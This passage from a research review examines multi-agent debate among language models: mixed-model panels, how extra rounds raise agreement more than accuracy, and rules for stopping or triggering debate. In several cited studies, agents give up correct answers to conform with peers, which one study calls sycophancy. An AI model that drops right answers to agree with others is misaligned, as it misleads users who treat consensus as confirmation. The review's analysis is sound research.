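| Laddha and colleagues, Qwen and Llama | +1.3 | −2.1 | Not reported |

Every mixed panel in the table beat its average member, but only Hegazy's panels beat their best member, and only one of those panels was compared with copies of one model. The results of Nilayam and colleagues are not in the table because they don't include the added model's score. They show that Llama agents do better with a different model, probably a stronger one, than with copies of themselves, but not whether the mixed panel beats copies of the stronger model.

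Hegazy's better results have several possible explanations. The tests were all in mathematics, where Lu and colleagues also found checking more useful than on factual questions. A summariser put the arguments in order between rounds. The models were older, so their mistakes may have been less alike, since Goel and Kim both found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. A single small study could also have overestimated the effect. None of these explanations has been tested directly here.

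These experiments also don't compare the mixed panel's debate with a vote over its first answers, so even a real advantage over copies of one model could come from the variety of those answers rather than from the debate.

The mixed panels used models well behind the current frontier, and the researchers chose them by name or size rather than by how much their errors differed. A panel of equally strong models whose mistakes overlap less might do better. The results so far are a reason to rely on a mixed panel only if it beats its best member on a labelled test.

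### When members differ widely in ability

A weak member can lower a panel's accuracy even if its errors are completely unrelated to everyone else's. Suppose three models vote on yes-or-no questions and make independent errors. The best is right with probability *p* and each of the other two with probability *q*. The vote differs from the best model's answer only when the other two agree against it. They correct it with probability (1 − *p*)*q*² and overrule a right answer with probability *p*(1 − *q*)². Adding them therefore helps only if

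*q*/(1 − *q*) > √(*p*/(1 − *p*))

If the best model is right 80% of the time, each of the others must be right more than 67% of the time. The threshold rises to 75% if the best model is right 90% of the time, and to 87.5% at 98%. It is lower when there are more answer options, because the other two models must choose the same wrong option to outvote the best one.

Debate can do better or worse than this vote, depending on which models persuade the others. In the experiment by Nilayam and colleagues, the two Llama agents outnumbered gpt-oss-120b but moved towards the right answers. *Talk Isn’t Always Cheap* instead reports that accuracy fell during debates, even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. Models often gave up right answers after reading their peers' reasoning, and tended to agree rather than challenge a mistake.

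If the three Qwen judges had made independent errors, a majority vote would have been right about 93% of the time, five points more than Qwen3-4B alone. Their debate scored 84.5%, below both, so the gap in ability alone can't explain the result. The judges must have made many of the same errors, changed right verdicts to wrong ones during the debate, or both.

Bilgin and colleagues left GPT-5-mini out of their mixed panels because it was so much stronger than the other models. Alone, it averaged 83.5% on the same four tests, almost 18 points above the mixed panel of three. Its average fell slightly, to 82.9%, when it debated with two copies of itself.

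GPT-5-mini judged the weaker models' debates. When the agents disagreed after the first round, it scored their arguments for qualities such as logic and evidence, and the scores helped decide the answer. With this judge the mixed panel averaged 65.7%, about the same as without it, even though GPT-5-mini could have answered far more of the questions correctly itself. A user with one much stronger model should therefore have it answer first, and add weaker models only if a test shows that they catch its mistakes.

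## What do further rounds do to agreement and to error detection?

Further rounds increase agreement among agents far more reliably than they increase accuracy. When copies of one model debate, they all end up with the same wrong answer more often than copies that reconsider alone for the same number of rounds. If accuracy improves, most of the gain comes in the first few rounds.

Further rounds can raise agreement without raising accuracy. Suppose three agents answer 200 questions. They agree on 100, where they are right 95 times, and split two to one on the other 100, where the majority is right 60 times. If every dissenter joins the majority in the next round, the share of unanimous answers rises from 50% to 100%, but accuracy stays at 77.5%. Before that round, a user who checked only the split questions would have found 40 of the 45 wrong answers. Afterward, the user can no longer use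 disagreement to choose which answers to check.

### Debating compared with reconsidering alone

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, tracked agreement and accuracy on 2,400 questions. A third covered knowledge and reasoning, a third moral judgement, and a third safety, such as whether to refuse a harmful request. Only 1,700 of the questions had a reference answer. Three copies of one model answered independently, then read one another's latest responses in each of three rounds.

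A model can improve just by trying again, so in the control the same agents answered for the same number of rounds, but each was given only its own previous response. The researchers also ran both versions for twelve rounds on 600 of the questions. In the table, "wrong consensus" means that all three agents gave the same wrong answer, and a "split panel" is one whose first answers were not unanimous.

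| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after three rounds of debate, compared with a vote on the first answers | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Wrong consensus after three rounds of debate, compared with reconsidering alone | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |
| Split panels unanimous after twelve rounds of debate | 98.9% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| Split panels unanimous after twelve rounds alone | 36.8% | 35.9% | 35.4% |

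The accuracy gains are small, and Llama's could be due to chance. Batra and colleagues say the vote and the debate use the same amount of computation, but the vote counts only the three first answers, while the debate takes twelve calls. A vote over twelve answers might have closed the gap. The gains were also measured only on questions where the grading program could read every answer. Counting unreadable answers as wrong would raise the gain to about three points, because most of the unreadable answers came before the debate began.

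The rise in wrong consensus is larger and more consistent. After three rounds of debate, the Qwen panel was wrong on 10.8% of questions and unanimously wrong on 9.8%, so about nine in ten of its mistakes were unanimous. Agents that reconsidered alone had similar accuracy but were unanimously wrong on only 6.6% of questions, or roughly six in ten of their mistakes.

Debate mostly increased support for the answer that most agents already gave. When agents began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, they settled on the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. When the first majority was wrong, the Qwen and Llama panels ended unanimous on that wrong answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% and 43% when agents reconsidered alone.

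No agent changed its answer after the first exchange in 90% of the Qwen panels, 88% of the Gemma panels and 70% of the Llama panels. Between the sixth and eleventh rounds, results changed by about half a point, while the agents wrote about eight million tokens.

By the twelfth round, three debating agents were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 effective votes on questions they initially disagreed on, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents reconsidering alone. The formula is the same one used in Kohli's study of nine judges. Agents that give the same answer are right or wrong together, so agents that are nearly always unanimous count as about one vote, whether or not debate improved their answers. The low count is a reason not to treat three agreeing agents as three separate confirmations, but it is not further evidence that debate made the answers worse.

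### What makes an agent change its answer?

When an agent changes its answer, the new answer is often determined before the agent writes any reasoning. Batra and colleagues tested this by taking responses in which an agent had changed its answer, deleting the reasoning, and forcing the model to answer immediately after reading the other agents' messages.

When Qwen agents changed their answer during debate, the forced answer already matched their eventual answer 65.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% when they changed it while working alone. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma. When agents kept their previous answer, the forced answer matched it 97% to 99% of the time, so the method recovers an agent's answer when the agent has one.

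The written explanation is therefore weak evidence that an agent checked its peers' arguments before agreeing with them. But an agent that decides early may still have evaluated the arguments as it read them. Qwen moved about twice as far towards its peers' view when it saw only their reasoning as when it saw only their final answers. It therefore did more than count answers, which is all that Choi and colleagues assume agents do in their martingale proof, but an agent that responds to reasoning can still accept a persuasive mistake.

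A message's influence also depends on who it is attributed to. An agent leaned more towards a peer's message when the same text was labelled as the agent's own earlier response. Peers described as having a strong record on similar questions were also more persuasive than those described as having a poor one. The described record mattered more than whether the peer was presented as a professor or a member of the public.

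Speaking order matters when agents take turns. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, put two copies of a weaker model in a panel with one stronger model and ran four rounds on about 800 multiple-choice questions. On questions where the two models disagreed when asked alone and the debate settled on one of their answers, the stronger model's answer won about 80% of the time when that model spoke first and 59% when it spoke last. Speaking last also lowered the panel's average accuracy from 68.8% to 66.4%.

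In one example, the agents were asked what determines the standard dimensions of a machine key, the part that locks a gear to a shaft. Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked alone, correctly chose the diameter of the shaft. When it answered after two copies of the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had chosen the thickness of the key, it agreed with them, and the panel kept the wrong answer through all four rounds. When Xu and colleagues told Flash to be less agreeable, it defended the right answer, and both copies of Flash-Lite switched to it in the second round. Across all the tests, this instruction raised accuracy from 66.4% to 68.1%, recovering most of the accuracy lost when the stronger agent spoke last.

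### How a larger panel loses right answers

Bertalanič and Fortuna made a similar comparison in their ten-agent panels after two exchanges. They tested three small models on GSM-Hard and difficult MMLU questions in subjects such as physics and formal logic. In the table, agreement is the average share of the ten agents that gave the most common answer.

| Test and model | Accuracy, debate | Accuracy, alone | Agreement, debate | Agreement, alone |
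|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 83.5% | 73.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 67.6% | 46.5% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 42.3% | 55.2% |
| Hard MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 90.1% | 81.7% |
| Hard MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 79.6% | 64.0% |
| Hard MMLU, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 83.5% | 84.1% |

Debate can lower accuracy without producing consensus. It was less accurate in all six comparisons, though the two Llama differences were not significant. It raised agreement for Qwen and Llama but not for Ministral. On GSM-Hard, Ministral agents abandoned 70% of their correct answers after reading their peers' responses, and their answers became more scattered.

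Debate also lost correct answers that only a minority of agents held. At first, at least one Qwen agent had the right answer on 39.7% of GSM-Hard problems. That share rose to 66.3% after one exchange, then slipped to 64.5% after two. When agents reconsidered alone, it rose to 70.0% and then 70.3%. Ministral's share fell from 57.0% to 53.0% by the end of debate, but rose to 67.0% when agents reconsidered alone. Among the problems that Ministral solved alone but not in debate, at least one agent had started with the right answer on 96%, and most of the ten agents had on 56%.

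Copies of a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, agreed even more readily. On GSM-Hard, they reached 79.3% agreement alone and 96.5% after debating, but their accuracy was 63.0% alone and 58.6% after debating. After the debate, at least one agent had the right answer on only 59.9% of problems, so a better voting rule could have recovered almost no more correct answers.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also report that up to 85.5% of agents adopted the majority's answer, which they call sycophancy. This measure seems to include agents that already held that answer. In another control, agents read solutions to unrelated multiple-choice questions, and about 25% matched the majority letter, as they would by chance with four options. The accuracy losses are better evidence of harm, but some of them are fragile too. Qwen scored six points lower on the MMLU questions with debate than when reconsidering alone, but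 when the researchers increased the randomness of its answers, it scored 61.7% with debate and 60.0% alone.

Agents also came to agree on early mistakes in a larger collection of debates. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) classified the errors in 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer. Individual reasoning errors were more common in the first answers. Errors in reaching agreement increased once agents had read one another's responses, and failures to correct earlier mistakes increased in later rounds.

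Reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates (35% of each), but agents agreed too early in 71% of the failed debates and only 20% of the successful ones. Some of this gap may come from labelling, since early agreement looks more premature when the answer is wrong.

### When later rounds help, and when they stop helping

The first exchange of arguments can still be useful. In *Completing Missing Annotation*, Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026) used debate to decide whether a passage supports the answer to a search query. They assigned opposite positions to two copies of Llama-3.3-70B. If the agents agreed within two rounds, their label stood; otherwise, a person decided. In the first round, each agent knew the other's assigned position but had not read any argument for it, so the first exchange of arguments came in the second round.

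Across 116,622 passages, the agents agreed on 89.6% after the first round and 96.5% after the second. On a test set of 700 passages labelled by experts, raising the limit from one round to two increased balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for relevant and irrelevant passages) from 90.0% to 93.3%, while a limit of three gave 93.2%. Another copy of the model settled any remaining disagreements.

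Ban and colleagues also made the agents continue to the fifth round in 651 cases where they had agreed after the first. Wrong consensus fell from 5.0% to 3.9% in the second round, then returned to 5.0% in the third and 5.1% in the fourth and fifth. The researchers warn that going beyond two rounds can amplify wrong consensus, mainly by pushing ambiguous passages towards "irrelevant". But the rise from the second round to the fifth is only about eight cases. This is good evidence that the extra rounds did not help, but weaker evidence that they did harm.

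Improvement lasted longer in a pilot by Xu and colleagues on 50 science questions from GPQA Diamond. Averaged over ten pairings of weaker and stronger models, accuracy and unanimity rose until about the fourth round, then changed little. The agents spoke in turn, so the second and third speakers saw earlier answers even in the first round. With only 50 questions, the round at which improvement stopped is uncertain.

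### Why the results differ

The studies use different baselines for later rounds. The pilot on GPQA Diamond compares them with the first round, which cannot show whether agents improved by reading one another's answers or just by trying again. In the experiment by Bertalanič and Fortuna, Qwen agents scored slightly higher on GSM-Hard after reconsidering alone (61.0%) than after debating (58.8%). A single answer scored 25.6%, so a comparison with the first round alone would have made debate look very effective. The first prompt had asked for at most four lines of working, so any second attempt gave the model more room to calculate.

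The effect of further rounds may also depend on differences in ability between agents. In the GPQA Diamond pilot, a stronger model took time to persuade two weaker ones, especially when it answered last. In a group like this, later rounds can raise accuracy if at least one agent still gives the right answer after the first round. Three equally able copies can't improve in this way because none is stronger than the others.

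The effect of debate varies by task, even for the same model. In the experiment by Batra and colleagues, Qwen with debate beat the vote by 15 points on questions in academic disciplines but matched or trailed it on other kinds of question. Llama gained about four points on safety questions and lost about four on knowledge questions. Relevance labelling may suit debate better than recalling facts, because both agents can see the passage and must quote the sentences they rely on.

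New evidence can help agents more than further discussion. Pitre and colleagues found that letting agents look up documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that require combining several facts.

Length limits can also make debate look worse than it is. Reading peers' answers made Ministral's own answers to the MMLU questions longer, and with a limit of 350 tokens, 82% were cut off before the final answer by the last round. Debate then scored 26 points lower than having the model reconsider alone. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the gap was 3.3 points. Ministral's large loss on GSM-Hard has another cause, since almost all of its answers there were complete.

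### Do agents that agree on an answer share the same reasons?

Agents can reach the same answer for incompatible reasons, and a vote would still count this as full agreement. Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, give the example of three agents that all recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat but give different explanations of how it works, which cannot all be true.

To measure how common this is, Wang and Yang had three copies of Qwen2.5-72B answer about 1,000 medical questions from two test sets, then exchange responses once. When at least two copies chose the winning answer, a program split their explanations into steps and matched each step with the closest one in another of those explanations. It then measured how often the matched steps contradicted each other and how similar they were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical.

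| | Contradictions before | Contradictions after | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 10.4% | 3.5% | 0.801 | 0.787 |
| MedThink-Bench | 14.4% | 5.4% | 0.801 | 0.769 |

Contradictions became rarer, but the explanations did not become more similar. The researchers suggest that agents delete disputed steps without replacing them with shared ones. Accuracy did not change significantly on either test, so the drop in contradictions was not a sign of better answers.

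The drop in contradictions is less certain than it looks, because the program could not score a question if no two agents gave the same answer. The share of such questions on MedQA rose from 0.4% before debate to 15.2% after it. If every pair of agents on those questions had contradicted each other completely, contradictions would have risen. The increase in questions with no matching answers is also surprising, and is the opposite of what Batra and colleagues found. Unreadable answers may explain some of these cases.

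Two sound arguments for the same answer are stronger evidence than one argument repeated, but Wang and Yang count different, compatible arguments as a severe failure. Contradictory explanations are a better reason to distrust an answer than explanations that merely differ.

Making agents share reasons did not make them more accurate either. In a second version of the debate, agents had to support every claim with a medical fact and state whether they agreed with one another's claims. Similarity after debate rose to about 0.91 on both tests. Accuracy was lower than in the ordinary debate, by 2.4 points for Qwen and by 6.0 points in a smaller test of Llama 3.3 70B, although neither difference was significant. The format is still useful to a person checking the debate because it left more contradictions visible, at 9.8% on MedQA compared with 3.5%.

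### Few round-by-round results exist for mixed panels

Very few experiments report both agreement and accuracy after each round for mixed panels, and none of those found here also has the agents reconsider alone. The closest is the GPQA Diamond pilot, where eight of the ten pairings combined different families, and agreement and accuracy both rose until about the fourth round. But the pilot averages all ten pairings and always includes a stronger model, so it does not show what mixing families contributed. In the experiment by Nilayam and colleagues, a different and probably stronger model also improved its peers, but nearly all of the gain came in the first exchange.

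*WISE* (2025) reports that a panel of GPT and Claude 3 models improved its accuracy on SMART-840, a set of visual puzzles, from nearly 55% in the first round to about 65% in the third. It is unclear how much the panel's final answers improved, because *WISE* plots two measures of accuracy and does not specify which one these figures come from. One measure counts a puzzle as solved if a right answer has appeared in any round so far, so it cannot fall.

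Panels that mix model families may leave more disagreements unresolved. After two rounds of relevance labelling, pairs of Llama and Qwen agents still disagreed on about 6.5% of passages, compared with 3.5% for two Llamas and 2.6% for two Qwens. On the passages where they agreed, the mixed pairs had a balanced accuracy of 92.3% or 93.7%, depending on which model started on which side, compared with 95.2% for two Llamas and 89.0% for two Qwens. Using a mixed pair would therefore leave more passages to check and, compared with two Llamas, less accurate labels on the rest.

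Even with the most recent models, agents may express disagreement without changing their answers. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, ran debates on 50 opinion questions with copies of one model, with three versions of GPT-5.6, and with a mixed panel of GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. When the instructions told agents to test one another's positions, 43.7% of replies in two-member mixed panels leaned towards disagreement, compared with 12.0% for copies. But mixed agents changed their chosen option in only 4.8% of turns, and copies in 4.1%. In every kind of panel, agents still held their original option at the end in at least 92% of cases.

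These agents seem to change their answers much less readily than the small models in the other experiments. But the questions had no right answers, so the study cannot show whether the agents were resisting bad arguments or ignoring good ones.

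## When should a debate stop, and when should it not start?

A debate can usually stop after two or three exchanges, and it need not start when the first answer is very likely to be right. Elaborate stopping rules have added little accuracy over a short fixed limit. Skipping debates that seem unnecessary saves far more computation, but it leaves answers unchecked when the models are confident and wrong.

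| Rule | When the debate ends | Use of labelled questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | After a set number of exchanges | Optional, to choose the number |
| Unanimity | When every agent gives the same answer | None |
| Stability | When the spread of answers stops changing | Required in the version by Hu and colleagues |
| Statistical guarantee | When a calibrated rule leaves only one answer | Required |

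### A fixed number of rounds

*Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive stopping in debates where each agent reads only some of its peers, chosen at random. Stopping at round 3, after two exchanges, gave the highest average accuracy and used the fewest tokens. Two adaptive rules based on the agents' answers helped on some tasks but used more tokens. Accuracy at round 3 was not significantly different from accuracy at rounds 2, 4 or 5, so the main advantage of the short limit is lower token use.

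A small pilot can help to choose the limit, and Xu and colleagues used theirs to settle on four rounds.

How the final answer is chosen may matter as much as when the debate stops. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) trains a model to decide both. With Llama-3.1-8B agents, it averaged 57.3% across five tests. The average was 52.3% when the model chose only the stopping point and a majority vote chose the answer, and 51.9% when the model chose only the answer after a debate of fixed length.

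### Stopping at unanimity

Stopping when all agents agree is simple and needs no labelled data. It is a sensible way to save money, since agents that agree have little left to debate. But unanimity is weaker evidence of a correct answer after agents debate than before, because agents often adopt their peers' mistakes.

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), every wrong decision was unanimous by round 3. Replacing one agent's vote with the verdict of a separate check corrected some errors before the debate but none after it, because one vote can change the outcome only if the agents disagree. Such a check should therefore be applied to the agents' independent answers, before they debate.

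In a more gradual version of the rule, a judge model scores how closely the agents' positions match, from 0 to 1, after each round. A high score means only that the agents agree, and they may still be wrong. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) uses these scores in a sequential probability ratio test, a standard method for deciding when there is enough evidence to stop collecting more. The user sets acceptable error rates for stopping too soon and for continuing too long. The paper presents the test as a way to control computation, not to improve answers.

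### Stopping when the answers settle

Hu and colleagues stop a debate when the number of correct judges has stopped changing much from round to round. In their experiments, seven copies of a model judge the same item, for example by choosing the better of two responses. If all seven agree, the debate on that item ends. Debates on the other items continue until the number of correct judges levels off.

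1. **Count.** After each round, the researchers count how many of the seven judges are right on each item in the dataset.
2. **Fit a model.** They describe the counts with a mixture of two beta-binomial distributions. In a beta-binomial, each item has its own chance of being judged correctly, and the seven judges then succeed or fail independently with that chance. Two components let the model describe a dataset where most judges are right on some items and most are wrong on others.
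3. **Compare rounds.** The fitted model gives the share of items whose chance of a correct judgement lies below any given level. The researchers find the level at which this share has changed most since the previous round. This largest change is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.
4. **Stop.** The debate ends once the statistic has been below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

For example, if 30% of items had less than a 50% chance of a correct judgement in one round and 27% did in the next, the change at the 50% level would be 0.03. The debate could stop only if the change was also below 0.05 at every other level, and if the following round also met this condition.

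Across six datasets and several small models plus Gemini 2.0 Flash, the rule stopped debates after two to eight rounds, with accuracy at most about one point below that of the full ten rounds. Debate beat a majority vote over the first judgements in 15 of 22 comparisons and lost in six. Its largest gain was about four points, for Gemini on an instruction-following test, but Llama-3.1-8B fell from 81.8% to 74.0% on questions about sport.

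The stability rule compares less favourably with a fixed limit. For Gemini, it used four to eight rounds and scored between 0.03 and 0.6 points higher than a fixed three rounds. These differences are well within the margins of error, so the extra rounds made almost no difference.

The method also needs an answer key, because it counts how many judges are correct, not just how many agree. It picks one stopping round for a whole dataset, so in practice it uses labelled questions to set a fixed round limit. Stability also does not indicate accuracy. On one dataset, the counts settled into two groups, with either all seven judges right or all seven wrong.

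### Stopping when an answer meets a statistical guarantee

*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction, a method that turns a model's probabilities into a set of answers with a known chance of including the right one. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B answered independently and then had three exchanges.

1. **State probabilities.** In every round, each agent gives a probability for every answer option.
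2. **Pool them.** The program averages the three agents' probabilities for each option, giving each agent equal weight.
3. **Calibrate.** The researchers run the same debate on questions with known answers. Each question gets a score of 1 minus the pooled probability of its right answer, so a high score means the panel thought the right answer was unlikely. With *n* questions and an accepted miss rate of α, they sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold, *q*.
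4. **Build the answer set.** For a new question, the program keeps every option with a pooled probability of at least 1 − *q*. If one option is left, the system returns it. If several are left, a person chooses among them. If none is left, a person reviews the whole question.

Suppose there are 99 calibration questions and α is 5%. The threshold is the 95th-lowest score, say 0.92, so the program keeps options with a pooled probability of at least 8%. Three agents give option A probabilities of 90%, 90% and 60%, and option B 5%, 5% and 35%. The pooled probabilities are 80% for A and 15% for B. All three agents rank A first, so a unanimity rule would return it. Under the conformal rule, the program keeps both options because both are above 8%, and refers the question to a person.

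If the new question comes from the same source as the 99 calibration questions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has at least a 95% chance of being at or below the threshold, in which case the set includes the right answer. This guarantee holds even if the agents' stated probabilities are poor, but poor probabilities make the sets larger. On the benchmarks, the sets included the right answer 93.0% to 97.6% of the time.

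The guarantee covers all questions together, so fewer than 95% of the answers returned automatically may be right. Suppose ten of 100 questions end with a single option, five of those options are wrong, and the sets for the other 90 questions all include the right answer. Coverage is 95%, but half the automatic answers are wrong. The guarantee also applies only to a round chosen in advance. A system that stops as soon as one option is left has several chances to stop on a wrong answer, and Wang and colleagues don't claim coverage for it.

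The table compares this early-stopping version, with α at 5%, against stopping at unanimity. It shows five of the eight MMLU-Pro subjects tested and LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. "Settled" is the share of questions on which the rule reached a single answer by the last round. Accuracy covers only the questions settled before the last round.

| | Settled, unanimity | Settled, conformal | Accuracy, unanimity | Accuracy, conformal |
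|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 87.7% | 6.2% | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| Engineering | 90.1% | 52.6% | 82.6% | 95.5% |
| Psychology | 96.7% | 54.1% | 83.7% | 94.7% |
| Physics | 95.1% | 87.2% | 90.9% | 95.7% |
| Mathematics | 97.8% | 98.2% | 94.9% | 94.6% |
| LogiQA | 97.1% | 25.7% | 75.6% | 89.2% |

The MMLU-Pro debates ended when all debaters agreed, which happened at round 1.4 to 1.8 on average, depending on the subject. Wang and colleagues count the independent answers as round 1 here, so most of these debates had one exchange or none. The debates reached the right answer in 68% to 95% of cases.

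The conformal rule was more accurate mainly because it left the harder questions to people. In law, it settled so few questions that the 90% figure is based on about 30. In mathematics, it barely helped, because the panel was already right about 94% of the time. The rule could reach 95% coverage by returning only the panel's top answer on nearly every question, so it flagged only four of the 35 questions on which the agents agreed on a wrong answer.

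A plain confidence cutoff caught almost as many unanimous errors as the conformal sets. By the last round, the agents were unanimously wrong on 586 of 4,158 MMLU-Pro questions. The conformal sets flagged 81.9% of these, along with 31.9% of the questions on which the agents were unanimously right. The cutoff, which sent a question to a person whenever the top pooled probability was below 95%, flagged 79.4% of the unanimous errors and 26.8% of the unanimous right answers. The conformal sets caught about 15 more errors but sent about 175 more right answers for review.

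### What happens to unresolved questions

If the agents never agree, the unanimity rule in this comparison picks the option with the highest pooled probability. The conformal rule instead gives a person a shortlist. At the last round, the shortlists averaged 3.8 of the ten options in engineering but 6.9 in law, where the person still has to do most of the narrowing.

A stricter guarantee makes the shortlists longer, and debate can lengthen them further. With α at 1%, the average shortlist for law questions grew from 8.6 options before any exchange to 9.2 after one. As agents become more certain, they give almost no probability to the right answer on the questions they get wrong. The threshold then has to be so lenient that nearly every option passes.

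The same team's later paper, *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), presents a rule whose guarantee still applies when the debate stops early. The rule compares each debate with the most similar past debates, judged by the top pooled probability and its lead over the runner-up. It takes the share of those past debates that gave the right answer, then subtracts one allowance for imperfect matches and another for chance. The system answers only if the result is above a set level. With the paper's settings, the allowance for chance is 7.6 percentage points for 512 past debates and 15.3 for 128, so the method needs a lot of labelled data.

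On MMLU-Pro, this system answered 71.1% of questions and got 93.9% of those right. A confidence cutoff tuned to answer the same share got 93.8% right. The formal guarantee was also very loose. It capped wrong automatic answers at 38% of all questions, although answering every question after the last round would have gotten only 16% wrong. It also depends on assumptions about how similar debates behave, which the researchers can test but not prove.

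### Opening a debate only when it might help

Skipping a debate saves more compute than stopping one early. In *Debate Only When Necessary* (Eo, Moon and colleagues, 2025), one model answers first, and the system measures its confidence, usually as the average probability the model gave to each token in its answer. If confidence is above a threshold, the system returns the answer. Otherwise two more agents answer, and all three revise once after reading one another's responses and confidence scores.

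Fan, Yoon and Ji (2025), in *iMAD*, argue that confidence alone is a poor trigger for debate, because models are often confident when wrong. Their single agent answers, argues against its own answer, and rates its confidence in both sides. A small classifier then decides whether to start a debate, using 41 features of the text, such as hedging words, to detect signs of hesitation. They trained the classifier on two datasets that they did not use in the main tests.

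The table averages the results. Eo and colleagues tested five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen2.5-72B, on StrategyQA and on MuSR, which asks questions about short stories such as murder mysteries. Fan and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on six question sets, three with images.

| | One answer | Debate on every question | Debate only when triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eo and colleagues, MuSR | 52.8%, 1 call | 53.3%, 6 calls | 54.7%, 1.4 calls |
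| Eo and colleagues, StrategyQA | 75.1%, 1 call | 76.0%, 6 calls | 76.1%, 2.3 calls |
| Fan and colleagues, six tests | 81.1%, 1,324 tokens | 84.7%, 5,701 tokens | 86.4%, 2,053 tokens |

The savings are large, but the accuracy gains may not all come from debate. Judging by the number of calls, Eo and colleagues' system debated only about three of the 229 StrategyQA questions with Llama-3.3-70B, yet it got five more right than the single-answer baseline. Debate can't explain all five, so the system's first answers must have differed from the baseline's, perhaps because of the prompt.

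In Fan and colleagues' results, most of the selective system's lead over full debate comes from GSM8K, where it scored 84.8% and full debate scored 76.4%. A single answer scored 71.3% there, lower than the much older GPT-3.5 scored in Du's experiment, which suggests a problem with the set-up or the grading. On the other five tests, the selective system led full debate by 0.4 points.

A trigger that starts a debate only when the first model is unsure can raise accuracy by preventing harmful debates. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) tested debate on classifying how the parts of an argument relate to one another. Debating every case corrected 249 labels but made 236 correct ones wrong. When the first model was very sure of its label, 62% of the changes were for the worse, while debate clearly helped when the model was unsure. Limiting debate to the least certain cases meant debating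 only 14% of all cases.

Disagreement between two models can also trigger a debate. In *HCP-MAD* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B answer independently, and the system returns their answer if they match. If not, the two debate until they agree or reach the round limit. The debate also ends early if they keep their conflicting answers, or swap answers with each other, twice in a row. Unresolved questions go to a weighted vote among additional agents, some of which solve the problem afresh while others review a summary of the debate.

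This system scored 86.3% on MMLU and 54.0% on GPQA. Debate among copies of Qwen scored 83.9% and 46.0%, and debate among copies of Llama scored 78.0% and 49.5%. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the trigger, because the system also combined two models and added a larger vote.

Using disagreement to trigger debate also concentrates debate in the cases where persuasion can do the most harm, as it did among the judges Laddha and colleagues tested.

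### Errors that never start a debate

If debate starts only when models disagree, two models that make the same mistake will skip it and the system will return the wrong answer. In the MMLU-Pro experiment by Wang and colleagues, the three agents agreed from the start on 2,195 questions. On about 117 of these, or 5%, they ended up unanimously choosing a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues report only that more than 75% of the answers their two models agreed on were right, so the error rate on hard questions could be much higher.

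Debating those questions would probably correct few of them, because no agent starts with a different answer to defend. A confidence trigger misses more corrections, since another model might have objected to the first one's confident mistake. Fan and colleagues ran the full debate on every question, so they could measure what the trigger missed. Averaged over the six tests, it prevented about 81% of the debates that would have spoiled a right answer, but it also skipped about 34% of those that would have corrected a wrong one. On MMLU it skipped half of the useful debates, which the researchers attribute to wrong answers that sounded fluent and confident.

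Adjusting the threshold can recover some of these debates but uses more compute, and it can't reveal an error that every model makes confidently. Finding those errors requires evidence from outside the panel, such as a document search or a person checking a random sample of the answers that passed without debate. If 5% of those answers are wrong, a sample of 300 should contain about 15 errors, enough to estimate the error rate to within about 2.5 percentage points.
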